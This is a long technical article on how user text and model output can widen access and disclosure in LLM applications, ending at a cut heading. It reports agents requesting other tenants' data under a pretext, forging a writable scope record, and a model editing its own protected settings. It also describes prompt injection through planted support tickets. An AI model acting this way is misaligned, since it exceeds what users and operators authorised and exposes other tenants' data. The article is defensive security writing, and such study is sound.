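# How prompts and model output influence access control and disclosure in LLM applications

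## Where text enters access and disclosure decisions

Access control determines which users may read or change which data. In conventional software, the programmer writes a fixed procedure in which a user signs in, the program looks up what that user may see, and the database returns only those records. In applications built on large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce ordinary text, a component turns what the user types into a search filter, a database query or the recipient address for an email, so what the user receives depends partly on how the request is worded. A parser is any component that turns text into a structured value that later steps act on, whether it is ordinary code or a model.

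Much of the text comes from people who do not set the access rules. Users type some of it, and other people write the documents, emails and tickets that the application reads. All of this text is untrusted, and so is the model's output, which is influenced by it. Even an honest customer's question is untrusted, because the customer does not set the rules.

### A support assistant with several tenants

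Suppose a vendor sells billing software and runs one support assistant for all its customers. Each customer organisation is a tenant, and all tenants' data sit in the same system. Two tenants are Alder, a chain of dental clinics, and Birch, a freight company. The assistant is a language model plus the program around it (the host). It can search a shared store of contracts, manuals and support tickets, query a database of invoices, and send email. Alder's bookkeeper uses the assistant and is allowed to see only Alder's data. An engineer at the vendor, who handles tickets from both companies, also uses it and is allowed to see both companies' data.

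One morning the bookkeeper types: "Why was our March invoice higher than February's? Please send the explanation to our accountant too."

The server has to know who is asking before it passes the question on. Authentication establishes the user's identity, here through a password and a signed token that accompanies each request. Authorization decides whether that user may do a particular thing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two apart because they fail differently. An application can know who sent a request and still grant something that person has no right to. The server can compute the set of data the bookkeeper may see from her identity and the vendor's policy, without reading her question. That set is her access ceiling, and the property at issue later is whether text can only restrict what she gets within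 it or can also give her access to data outside it.

In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) describe a production system that parses text even at sign-in, when the identity service lists a user's tenants as group names containing a number. During development, they found that their parser accepted decimal digits from any script, so a group name with its number in Devanagari digits resolved to the same tenant as the ordinary spelling. An administrator would have seen two different groups in the list. They restricted the parser to the digits 0 to 9.

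### Searching the documents

The assistant now looks for relevant documents, usually through retrieval-augmented generation, which a team at Facebook AI Research introduced in 2020. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the technique into three stages. Ahead of time, software cuts the documents into chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. When a question arrives, the retriever converts it the same way, fetches the chunks with the nearest vectors, and often has a second model reorder them. The host then pastes the best few into the prompt beside the question, and the model writes an answer from both.

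Nothing in that procedure concerns ownership. A Birch contract that explains a price rise in March may lie closer to the bookkeeper's question than anything Alder has on file. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing condition out. For a query *q*, a user *u* and a threshold θ, a secure search returns document *d* only if

relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit,

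where *P* is the authorization policy. The wording of the query appears in the first condition and not in the second. When they ran searches with only the first condition in force, between 98 and 100 per cent of their probes brought back another tenant's data.

Developers usually impose the second condition with a metadata filter, which tests stored attributes such as the tenant a document belongs to. In the bookkeeper's search, "tenant is Alder" can come from her sign-in, but "dated February or March" has to come from her sentence, and a model is good at extracting it. Problems can arise if the developer lets the same model fill in the tenant too, which is less work than keeping the two separate.

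### Querying the database

The invoice amounts are in the database, which a language model cannot reach by itself because it only produces text. The host therefore gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and typed arguments, and the model outputs a structured request with a tool's name and argument values. The host runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. For the bookkeeper, the request might name an invoice lookup, with customer number 1041 and two months as arguments. In other designs, the model writes the whole query in SQL, the standard database language.

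Baig and colleagues point out that the model samples those values from a distribution that depends on everything in its context window (all the text it has available at once), including documents it has just retrieved. Checking that the customer number is a number does not help much, because another customer's number would also pass. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two controls that developers tend to conflate: capability gating, which determines which tools are available, and per-call authorization, which determines whether this call, with these values, is allowed for this user now. An audit of the public code of three widely used toolkits (LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) found that all three supply capability gating by default. None supplies deterministic per-call authorization that fails closed, meaning that it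 blocks the call when a check fails or an error occurs. Developers can add this check themselves, so the finding applies to the toolkits' defaults, not to every product built on them.

### Instructions hidden in data

Suppose someone at Birch files a support ticket that contains an ordinary complaint followed by instructions to any assistant that reads it. Later, the vendor's engineer asks the assistant to summarise open tickets. If the model follows the ticket's instructions, this is prompt injection, which occurs when a model follows instructions in text it was given as data. The injection is indirect because the ticket's author never talks to the assistant in that session. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile instructions into the chat.

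Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection, in which a visitor types a fragment of database language into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can never run as a command. A language model has no separate channel for instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and that the developer's instructions and a stranger's document are both just tokens. Detectors, special training and markers around quoted material make attacks succeed less often, but David C doubts that anything will eliminate them entirely.

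A further difficulty is that people often want a model to follow instructions it finds while doing a task. A tool's documentation, for example, changes what the model does, and should. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant that is asked to summarise one software issue, discovers that it depends on another, and sensibly summarises both. They think what separates this from an attack is who supplied the new instruction and how far it changes the task. Both are hard to determine from the instruction's text alone.

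It is unclear how often prompt injection causes damage, despite its reputation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) covers the latest ranking from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but it would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it and few clear-cut cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare.

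### Access and disclosure

The assistant has now read Alder's contract and two invoices and has an explanation, which is that a discount expired. It shows this to the bookkeeper and emails it to the accountant. Access concerns what the system reads for a user, while disclosure concerns what information reaches which person. The bookkeeper was entitled to see everything the assistant read, but the accountant works for another firm and has no account with the vendor, so the email is a disclosure that no check on reads could have assessed. The email is harmless here because the bookkeeper asked for it, but the reads would have looked the same if the address had come from text planted in a ticket. Surapani and colleagues make this point with the sequence of reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, which there may be reason to forbid even if a policy allows each step alone.

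Access can also occur without disclosure. For example, a search engine may fetch a Birch chunk that the host discards before it reaches the model. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak a chunk once it is in the prompt, so they require tenants to be separated before that point.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the industry, as an open question, how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the combined answer. The question appears in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

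### The values that decide

Between the bookkeeper's sentence and the accountant's inbox, text can settle seven kinds of value on which access or disclosure depends.

| Value | How it arises in the support assistant | What a wrong or hostile value could change |
|---|---|---|
| Search filter | "Our March invoice" becomes conditions on date, type and perhaps tenant | Without the right tenant condition, Birch's documents enter Alder's answer |
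| Database query | The model writes SQL to compare two months | A query that omits the tenant returns every customer's rows |
| Tool argument | The model supplies a customer number | Another valid number selects another company's records |
| Claimed role | A user writes "I am the account administrator" and the host records it | The server applies the administrator's permissions to someone else |
| Permission policy | A model turns a task description into a list of allowed actions | One rule that is too broad admits every later call that fits it |
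| Sensitivity verdict | A model labels a contract clause as safe to share | A protected clause goes out under a harmless label |
| Recipient | "Our accountant" becomes an email address | Text the bookkeeper may read reaches a stranger |

Text can also enter the permission policy, although policies are supposed to be beyond the reach of untrusted text. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why it is tempting to base the policy on text anyway. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare in advance which permissions it needs, but an agent's task isn't known until someone types it. "Comment on this issue that we're done" implies permission to open one page and write in one box, a rule nobody could have written beforehand. If the user next asks for a summary, the rule has to change, and by then the model has read a page that strangers can edit.

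Mellafe Zuvic rejects any design in which the model writes or extends its own limits, arguing that an injection that can corrupt the call can also corrupt the limit. Under the proposed rule, no part of the policy may derive from model output at any stage, including drafts prepared offline. This works well when an operator can list the acceptable values, such as the bank accounts a merchant has verified. The rule is much harder to follow when the task is open-ended, the case Christodorescu and colleagues have in mind.

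Judgments about sensitivity are circular in a similar way. Many access systems grant or refuse access based on attributes of the user, the record and the circumstances. Surapani and colleagues observe that a system with no reliable source for an attribute such as sensitivity will either refuse too many requests or rely on a label from the model it is supposed to govern.

### The confused deputy

The harm a bad value can do depends on the authority of the program that acts on it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic example, an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep a file of usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler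 overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file's directory, but some users had legitimate access to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but it would need a new exception for each sensitive file added later. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

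*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the pattern to four conditions on a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*), meaning a right *r* over an object *o*:

1. *U* does not hold (*o*, *r*).
2. *D* does hold it.
3. *U* sends *D* a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, *D* exercises (*o*, *r*).

The support assistant meets all four if the vendor builds it the easy way, with a single service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The account needs access to every tenant's invoices because any tenant may ask. The bookkeeper has no right to read Birch's invoices, but the assistant does, so a request from her with the wrong customer number is enough to complete the pattern. The database cannot catch the mistake because queries come from the same account whether the question came from Alder or from Birch. Keeping the two companies' data separate therefore depends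 entirely on the host and the model getting the values in the table right. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) includes this arrangement among its standard examples, describing an extension that is meant to read one user's documents but connects through a privileged account that can open everyone's. The same mismatch occurs inside a single company. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for all salaries, and the agent, which has access, fetches them.

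The person who benefits need not be the person using the assistant. In 2025 a team called General Analysis built a demonstration on the database platform Supabase that closely resembles the engineer's ticket summary. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) reports that the assistant connects under a role that bypasses row-level security, the database's own rules about who may read which rows. One ticket contains instructions that, according to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), lead the assistant to pull private data and write it into a text field that the ticket's author can see. This was a constructed scenario, not a breach, but every component behaved as configured. In terms of the four conditions, the ticket's author is *U*, and the ticket is the request.

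OWASP's advice is to run each action under the account of the user it serves, with the least privilege that will do, and to leave the decision to the downstream system. For the bookkeeper this settles the matter, because a deputy that holds only her rights cannot read Birch's invoices whatever number the model emits. It does much less for the engineer, who may see both companies. Baig and colleagues work out what remains. If a service accepts a tenant number and checks it against the list of tenants the user is entitled to, a successful injection can reach

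Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), taken over every tenant *t* in *E*(*p*),

where *E*(*p*) is that list for user *p*. The check passes each time, since the engineer really is entitled to Birch's rows, even if the task at hand concerned only Alder.

They tested this in 373 trials with eight model configurations. When the tool took a tenant number and validated it correctly, models given a plausible pretext asked for a tenant outside the task in 26 of 41 trials, and the service answered all 26. The design guarantees that the service answers such requests, whatever the sample size, but how often models make them could change with a better model. When the researchers removed the tenant number from the tool, the agents could no longer use it to request a different tenant. In 12 of 56 trials, they bypassed this restriction by forging the record of the user's scope, which the test had left writable.

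## What it means for text to restrict access and never widen it

A rule about one field in one tool, such as removing the tenant number, leaves other routes open. The vendor needs a guarantee that no text, by any route, can let a user obtain data from outside her access ceiling.

### The definition

Let *p* be the verified user and *s* the trusted state, which comprises the access rules, the list of who belongs to which tenant, and the stored data with their owners. Let *x* be all the untrusted text that reaches the application while it handles a request, from the user's own words to a planted support ticket. *D*(*p*, *s*, *x*) is the set of items that the application then discloses to the user, and *C*(*p*, *s*) is her access ceiling. The application has the restrict-only property if, for every *p*, *s* and *x*,

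*D*(*p*, *s*, *x*) ⊆ *C*(*p*, *s*),

where ⊆ means that every item in the set on the left also belongs to the set on the right.

Suppose the support assistant's store holds 1,000 documents, and Alder's staff may read 40 of them. The assistant may show the bookkeeper at most those 40. It may show her all 40, three, or none, depending on what she types. The assistant breaks the property if even one string, however unlikely, would make it show her one of the other 960.

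This requirement is demanding because it must hold for every *x*, including empty messages, malformed ones and messages from an attacker who has read the source code. A test suite tries only some of these texts. A system that leaks on even one attack in a thousand lacks the property.

The formula is useful only because the ceiling *C* does not depend on *x*. If a user writes "I am the account administrator" and the host raises her ceiling to match, everything she then receives is within the ceiling, even though her own text raised it. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) call this kind of defect self-attestation, in which a strict check tests a value supplied by the party being judged. An audit of their own software, which runs AI agents and decides when the agents' work is complete, found three cases. Their advice is to "never ask the subject a question you can answer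 yourself".

Text must not be able to rewrite the trusted state either. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026), a frontier model with no protection in place saved a change to one of its own protected settings on 25 of 72 requests.

The property doesn't require the ceiling to be sensible. If the vendor files a Birch contract under Alder by mistake, the bookkeeper can read it and the property still holds. Formal proofs have the same limit. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) proves that a working gate program makes the decision its mathematical definition prescribes for every policy, request and session state, but notes that this doesn't show the policy is good.

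The formula is also limited to what the user herself receives. Deliberate releases to other people, such as the email to the accountant, need a separate condition called robust declassification.

### Why an intersection is enough

A developer can secure the property without making the parser any better. Let *F*(*x*) be the set of documents that the parser's filter selects from the whole store, and let the host disclose only

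*D*(*p*, *s*, *x*) = *C*(*p*, *s*) ∩ *F*(*x*),

the documents that belong to both sets. Anything in both sets is in *C*, so *D* ⊆ *C*. The proof ends there, and it assumes nothing about *F*.

If the parser reads the bookkeeper's question correctly, *F* might contain her February and March invoices, and she gets those. If the parser wrongly selects Birch's documents, the intersection is empty and she gets nothing. If a prompt injection makes the parser select all 1,000 documents, she gets only the 40 she could already read. No text can get her more than this ceiling. In a design where the model fills in the tenant and nothing else checks it, *D* equals *F*(*x*) and she could get all 1,000.

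The same construction works for yes-or-no decisions, with AND in place of the intersection. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, describe a gateway between a model and its tools. From the user's request it derives a certificate, a short-lived record of the kinds of action and the data that the request covers. A tool call can go ahead only if

existing policy allows the call ∧ the certificate is valid ∧ the call fits the certificate,

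where ∧ means "and". They prove that every call the gateway accepts is one that the existing policy would have allowed, because the policy's approval is one of the three conditions. A classifier may well write the certificate, and an attacker may well mislead the classifier. The certificate can then fail to remove something it should have removed, but it can't add anything. The gateway applies the same rule to the list of tools that the model sees, so a bad certificate may hide a tool but never reveals an unauthorised one. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) uses intersection on credentials, where the technique is known as attenuation.

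These proofs assume that every disclosure passes through the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, includes this requirement among its eight design principles as complete mediation, and applies it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well. The paper also advises scepticism towards proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Suppose the support assistant reuses stored answers to repeated questions. The engineer asks why March invoices rose, and the answer draws on both companies' contracts. If the bookkeeper then asks the same question and gets the stored answer, she sees Birch's data, even though the code that computes the intersection is correct.

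### Four properties that are easy to confuse with it

Some systems let permissions only shrink as a task goes on. In *APPA* (2026), a control system for LLM agents, each new value that enters a run can preserve or restrict what the agent may do afterwards, but cannot expand it. Monotonic confinement, which limits how a model may rewrite a policy, is a similar rule. These rules compare current permissions with earlier ones, whereas the restrict-only property compares each disclosure with the ceiling. The bookkeeper can therefore ask for one invoice and then for all 40 documents without violating the restrict-only property. An agent that starts with both companies' data exceeds her ceiling from the start, even if it loses access at each step. The ceiling itself may rise, for instance when an administrator gives her access to a sister company, because that changes *s* and not *x*.

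One could instead require that text have no influence at all. This requirement is modeled on noninterference. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) explains noninterference as the requirement that an observer cannot distinguish two runs that differ only in their secrets. Replacing the secrets with text gives the condition *D*(*p*, *s*, *x*) = *D*(*p*, *s*, *x*′) for any two texts *x* and *x*′. A search engine that met this condition would return the same documents whatever anyone typed. It could still return all 1,000 documents to everyone, so the condition does not imply the restrict-only property.

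An operator can check the restrict-only property one run at a time. A monitor with access to the user's identity and the trusted state can compare each outgoing document with the ceiling and stop any that fall outside it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows that secure information flow, by contrast, is not a property of single runs, so watching one run cannot establish it.

Under denial by default, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle fail-safe defaults and credit it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a mechanism grants access only on explicit permission, a programming error tends to refuse somebody who should have access, and that person complains. If a mechanism lists the cases to exclude, an error tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed during normal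 use. Text can still widen access in a system that follows the principle. For example, a server might refuse everything by default and have one rule, which permits reads from the tenant named in the query. Every read then has an explicit grant, but the text of the query determines which tenant's data the rule makes available.

Staying inside the ceiling doesn't guarantee that an assistant chooses the right data. An assistant that never shows anyone anything has the restrict-only property. So does one that answers the engineer's question about Alder with Birch's contracts, since the engineer is allowed to read both. Zhu and Wang separate the two guarantees and measure the gap between them. In their example, a user asks for a summary of this period's records through an integration that also has permission to export in bulk. A bulk export would comply with the existing policy but go far beyond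 the request. To rule it out, they need two further assumptions, neither of which a classifier's confidence score establishes: that the certificate is no broader than an independently written account of what the request allows, and that each tool's real effects stay within its predicted ones.

In end-to-end runs with language models on 34 synthetic tasks, no unsafe action was completed, but the gateway accepted authority beyond the request at rates between 9 and 27 per cent, always as drafts that had not yet taken effect. These drafts count as failures in the evaluation because the system has accepted them and someone may later approve them. A stricter variant removed these cases but substantially reduced the amount of useful work done.

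### Adding a model as a second judge

Fixed rules are poor at deciding questions such as whether a contract clause is commercially sensitive, so developers are tempted to let a model decide. Whether the model can do harm depends on how the host combines its decision with the fixed rule's. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove the relevant result for gates that pass or reject an agent's finished work, and it also applies to access control if "pass" means granting a request.

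They define two error rates for a gate. The false-accept rate α is the share of bad cases that it passes, here forbidden requests that it admits. The false-reject rate β is the share of good cases that it rejects, here legitimate requests that it refuses. Let *G* be a gate that passes a request exactly when a fixed gate *G*₁ and a judge *G*₂ both pass it. Then

α(*G*) ≤ α(*G*₁) and β(*G*) ≥ β(*G*₁).

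To prove the first inequality, take any collection of forbidden requests. Let *A* be the ones that the fixed gate admits and *B* the ones that the judge admits. The combined gate admits *A* ∩ *B*, which is a subset of *A* and so has no more members. Dividing both counts by the size of the collection gives the inequality. For the second, take any collection of legitimate requests. The combined gate refuses every request that either component refuses, so its refusals include all of the fixed gate's. Neither proof depends on the judge's accuracy, so both inequalities hold even if the judge decides at random.

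With OR, one approval is enough, and the inequalities reverse. The combined gate admits *A* ∪ *B*, every forbidden request that either component lets through.

Suppose the fixed gate admits 2 of 100 forbidden requests and refuses 5 of 100 legitimate ones, while the judge admits 30 and refuses 12.

| | Fixed gate alone | Judge alone | Both must agree (AND) | Either is enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
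| Forbidden requests admitted, of 100 | 2 | 30 | 0 to 2 | 30 to 32 |
| Legitimate requests refused, of 100 | 5 | 12 | 12 to 17 | 0 to 5 |

The figures are ranges because the two components may or may not make mistakes on the same requests. If their errors were independent, AND would admit 0.6 forbidden requests on average (2 per cent of 30). Independence is not a safe assumption, since an oddly worded request may defeat both components. The upper limit of 2 holds whether or not the errors are independent.

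Suppose an attacker finds wording that makes the judge approve everything. Under AND, the combined gate still admits only the 2 forbidden requests that the fixed gate admitted alone, while under OR it admits all 100. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software combines gates only with AND and raises an error if a developer configures anything else. Saltzer and Schroeder compare requiring two approvals to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys that different people can hold, and they credit the point to R. Needham in 1973.

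Repeated attempts can get a request past the judge, but not past the fixed gate. If the judge's verdict varies at random and it approves a given forbidden request 30 per cent of the time, ten tries get at least one approval with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. The fixed gate wrongly allows 2 requests, and an attacker who can retry will eventually get those past the judge too. The other 98 fail every time because the fixed gate gives the same answer on each attempt.

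The result's guarantee for the combination is only as good as the fixed gate, which may be worse than its developer believes. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their repaired gates wrongly passed none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. When they damaged the work in new ways, the same gates wrongly passed 23.3 per cent. For access control, this is a reason to build the fixed gate from identity and ownership, which a program can look up, and to use the judge only to narrow access further.

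### The cost in refused requests

Under AND, the number of legitimate requests refused rises from 5 to between 12 and 17. These refusals would matter even if nobody attacked the system. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) gives the example of a hospital search that misses a record the physician is allowed to read, which can change a treatment decision.

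An attacker can also cause refusals on purpose. Suppose somebody edits a manual that the assistant often retrieves, adding a passage that leads the judge to classify any answer drawing on it as confidential. The bookkeeper then gets refusals to harmless questions. Her data are not disclosed and the restrict-only property holds, but the assistant has become useless to her. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that an attacker can still cause denial of service under their scheme. Saltzer and Schroeder treat unauthorised denial of use as a security violation, alongside unauthorised release and modification.

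Sending doubtful requests to a person avoids some refusals, but it gives an attacker another target. Zhu and Wang consider an attacker who floods reviewers with plausible drafts until they are exhausted or approve without looking. If the reviewer's approval is one more condition joined by AND, the ceiling still limits what a tired reviewer can approve. If a reviewer can override the ceiling, the reviewer's decision works like an OR.

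### Missing filters, negation and errors

The definition is most useful in cases where a check looks restrictive but lets something through. Several of these arise when information is missing.

Suppose the bookkeeper types only "help" and the parser returns no filter. A host that reads "no filter" as "everything" will show her the 40 documents in her ceiling if it computes the intersection, and 1,000 if it doesn't. Now suppose the lookup of her tenants fails and returns an empty list, and the code building the query leaves out empty conditions. The query then has no ceiling, so a request for "everything" returns everything. The host must therefore treat a missing ceiling as permission to see no documents, although it can safely treat a missing filter from text as no narrowing. Zhu and Wang's gateway is stricter than the property requires. If a certificate is missing, invalid or out of date,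 it refuses or asks the user to clarify, and never falls back on the broad permissions underneath.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check vacuous if it passes when the thing it checks is absent. They found 47 vacuous checks in their own published catalogue, in code that had already passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from its list of genuine ones, so it never examined an invented case that cited a series of law reports missing from that list. An access check that looks for forbidden tenant names in a query has the same flaw, because it passes any query that contains no tenant name.

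The order of operations decides whether a request with a negation, such as "Show me everything except the March invoices", is safe. Suppose 10 of Alder's 40 documents are March invoices. If the host first intersects the March invoices with Alder's documents and then takes the complement in the whole store, it returns the other 990 documents, 960 of which are outside the ceiling. If it treats the 40 documents as the entire store and removes the 10 invoices, it returns 30. The second method is safe for any combination of conditions, because no operation can reach a document outside the collection it starts from.

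When an access policy uses negation, leaving a fact out of a request can widen access. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006) show this in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* with a policy that lets anyone except doctors read a log. The first rule denies anyone with the role of doctor, the second permits everyone, and the first rule that applies decides. A doctor whose request lists that role is denied, but the same person gets permission if the request omits it.

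They call a policy language safe if adding facts to a request can never turn a grant into a refusal. In symbols, if *q* contains no more information than *q*′, then

decision(*q*) ≤ decision(*q*′),

where a refusal ranks below a grant. In a safe language a requester gains nothing by leaving facts out. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi prove that a core subset of XACML, a standard language for access policies, is unsafe, with the log as the counterexample. The languages based on first-order logic that they examine are safe. These treat "not a doctor" as a fact that somebody has to establish, whereas XACML infers it from the absence of "doctor". The stricter reading has a price, since requests may have to list many things that are not the case, and the policy may reach no decision if they don't.

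Safety in this sense gives part of the restrict-only property. Let *q*\* be the complete set of true facts about a user, and suppose that text can cause the host to forward only a part of it, *q*. If a safe language grants access given *q*, it would also grant access given *q*\*, so omitting facts gains no access that the full facts would not allow. This argument fails if text can add a false fact, such as a role the user does not hold. A ceiling computed without reading the text limits access in both cases.

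*PTaCL* (Crampton and Morisset, 2012) considers attribute hiding, in which users deliberately leave out facts. Suppose company A lets its employees read confidential files unless they also work for its competitor, B. Someone who works for both should be refused. But if she can hide her job at B, the rule against B's employees does not apply, and the policy lets her in. Crampton and Morisset believe they were the first to identify this as an attack, though the log policy from six years earlier has the same flaw.

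Hiding an attribute can also turn a refusal into "not applicable", the result when a rule doesn't cover a request. Organisations want this result because it lets them merge several departments' policies and distinguish requests that a department forbids from those outside its remit. But XACML's combining rules ignore "not applicable", so if hiding an attribute makes the only rule that would have refused "not applicable", another rule's permission decides the case. Crampton and Morisset therefore define "not applicable" combined with "allow" as "not applicable", and supply an operator that turns any result other than "allow" into a refusal.

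When a condition depends on a missing attribute, PTaCL works out the policy's result as if the condition had matched, adds "not applicable" in case it had not, and keeps the set of possible decisions. The system grants access only if the set contains nothing but "allow". Crampton and Morisset prove that, for suitably restricted conditions, removing attributes from a request can add decisions to this set but can't remove any. A refusal produced by the full request therefore stays in the set when someone withholds attributes, and the system still denies access.

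The proof has an exception, the case of the two employers. If the request still names employer A, the employer attribute is present, and policy evaluation cannot detect that a second value is missing. To cover this case, Crampton and Morisset (2012) assume that whatever supplies the attributes returns all the values of an attribute or none. A server that reads employment records from its own database can meet that assumption, but a model that gathers a user's employers from her emails cannot, since she may have mentioned only one. *A framework for the extended evaluation of ABAC policies* (Morisset, Willemse and Zannone, 2019) still describes the standard treatment of missing information as flawed and open to attribute hiding.

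**Errors.** Earlier work on policy languages assumed that an evaluation failed because of faulty hardware, software or networks, and tried to reach a decision anyway. Crampton and Morisset point out that a user can cause the failure by withholding an attribute. Text gives users more ways to cause one. For example, a host might parse the dates in a question before it checks the tenant, with a single error handler around both steps that logs the error and continues with the search. If a question mentions the thirteenth month, the date parser crashes, the host skips the tenant check, and the search covers all 1,000 documents.

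A tester who tries only sensible questions will never see this. The definition already covers it, because "every *x*" includes the odd question. The handler can fail closed by returning nothing, which always satisfies the property because the empty set is within every ceiling.

### A narrower search that shows new documents

It is tempting to test the property by adding a condition to a query and confirming that the results shrink. For search this test gives false alarms. A search engine usually returns a fixed number of best matches, written top-*k*, and a document left out by the condition frees a place for another. Suppose the assistant shows the three best matches and the store contains these documents, with similarity to the bookkeeper's question on a scale from 0 to 1:

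| Document | Tenant | Month | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of price rise | Birch | March | 0.94 |
| Contract renewal | Alder | January | 0.91 |
| Discount terms | Alder | March | 0.88 |
| February invoice | Alder | February | 0.86 |
| March invoice | Alder | March | 0.81 |
| Ticket about the March invoice | Alder | March | 0.77 |

The bookkeeper's search covers only the documents she is allowed to read. With no date condition, it returns the contract renewal, the discount terms and the February invoice. When she adds "only March", it returns the discount terms, the March invoice and the ticket. The broader search did not show the March invoice or the ticket, but nothing has leaked, because both belong to Alder. Birch's notice appears in neither list, although it is the closest match.

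Let *T*ₖ(*S*) be the *k* best matches in a collection *S*. *T*ₖ(*S*) always lies inside *S*, so a search that starts from *C* can return only documents in *C*. But if *S*′ is a smaller collection inside *S*, *T*ₖ(*S*′) may include documents that aren't in *T*ₖ(*S*). "Only March" is a narrowing because it reduces the documents eligible for the search from five to three, even though the results can gain documents as well as lose them.

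The host could instead rank the whole store first and remove forbidden documents afterwards. The three best matches overall are Birch's notice, the contract renewal and the discount terms, so the bookkeeper would get two documents instead of three. If the host also applied "only March" after ranking, she would get one. Both results stay within the ceiling, but both omit documents that matched her request and that she was entitled to see. *flexvec* (2026) reports a real case with a filter on message type rather than permission. An agent searched 240,000 chunks for a type with 3,961 members. The search picked the 200 closest chunks before applying the filter, and only one was of the right type. When the filter was applied first, the search scored all 3,961.

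Han and colleagues define the correct answer for access control as the *k* nearest items among those the user's role may read, which is *T*ₖ(*C*). They estimate that if a role may read one item in *n*, a search of a shared index must consider roughly *n* times as many candidates to recover that answer. The bookkeeper may read 40 of 1,000 documents, so *n* is 25 and a top-3 search should consider about 75. This is only an estimate. If all 40 of her documents rank below 75th place for some question, a host that filters after the search will show her nothing, while one that searches only those 40 will show her the best three.

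## Search filters and database queries built from text

To find records that belong to the user's tenant and match the user's request, the host sends the database a single query. This query usually combines the tenant condition with conditions derived from the user's text. Whether the tenant condition restricts the results as intended depends on which component wrote it and how the database interprets the full query.

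### From a question to a query

In self-querying retrieval, a term that LangChain's developers popularised, the model writes the metadata filter for a document search. The developer gives the model the name, type and possible values of each stored attribute. When a bookkeeper asks "What did we agree about discounts in March?", the model outputs a search phrase, "discounts", and a filter, "month is March". A filter with several conditions is a tree of comparisons joined by AND, OR or NOT. Document stores have different query languages, so a library translates the tree into the store's own. The store then ranks only the documents that satisfy the filter. Developers want the filter because vectors are poor at exact conditions such as dates, since a February invoice and a March invoice have nearly the same meaning.

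If the developer lists the tenant among the attributes, the model will fill that in too. Suppose Alder has a clinic in Birch Street. When the bookkeeper asks what Birch Street spent in March, a model could reasonably write "tenant is Birch", even without an attack.

For the invoice database, the model often writes the entire query, which developers call text-to-SQL. Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, divides the process into four steps. A model classifies the question, which sends it to the right tables. A model then translates it into SQL, the database runs the SQL without any model involved, and a model turns the resulting rows into prose. The bookkeeper's question about her invoices might become:

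```
SELECT month, total FROM invoices
WHERE tenant = 'Alder' AND month IN ('February', 'March')
```

The WHERE clause determines which rows the query returns. Without the clause's first condition, the query is still valid and still appears to answer the user's question, but it returns two months of invoices for every customer.

Databases also need finer access checks than document stores. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three: whether the user may see the customer or other entity in the question, whether her role or tenant covers that business area and data source, and which fields the system should mask. The system first has to work out which entity the question refers to, so text helps select what the system checks even when the text doesn't influence the rules. The paper places the checks outside the model and before the query runs. If the assistant offers a list of possible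 matches ("Did you mean Birch Freight or Birchwood Dental?"), the system has to check access before showing it, because the list discloses customers' names. If a question covers both data the user may see and data she may not, the system has to refuse, answer the permitted part and explain the gap, or ask her to narrow the question.

The vendor can put the tenant condition in the model's instructions, in the host's code or in the database.

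### Telling the model to include the tenant

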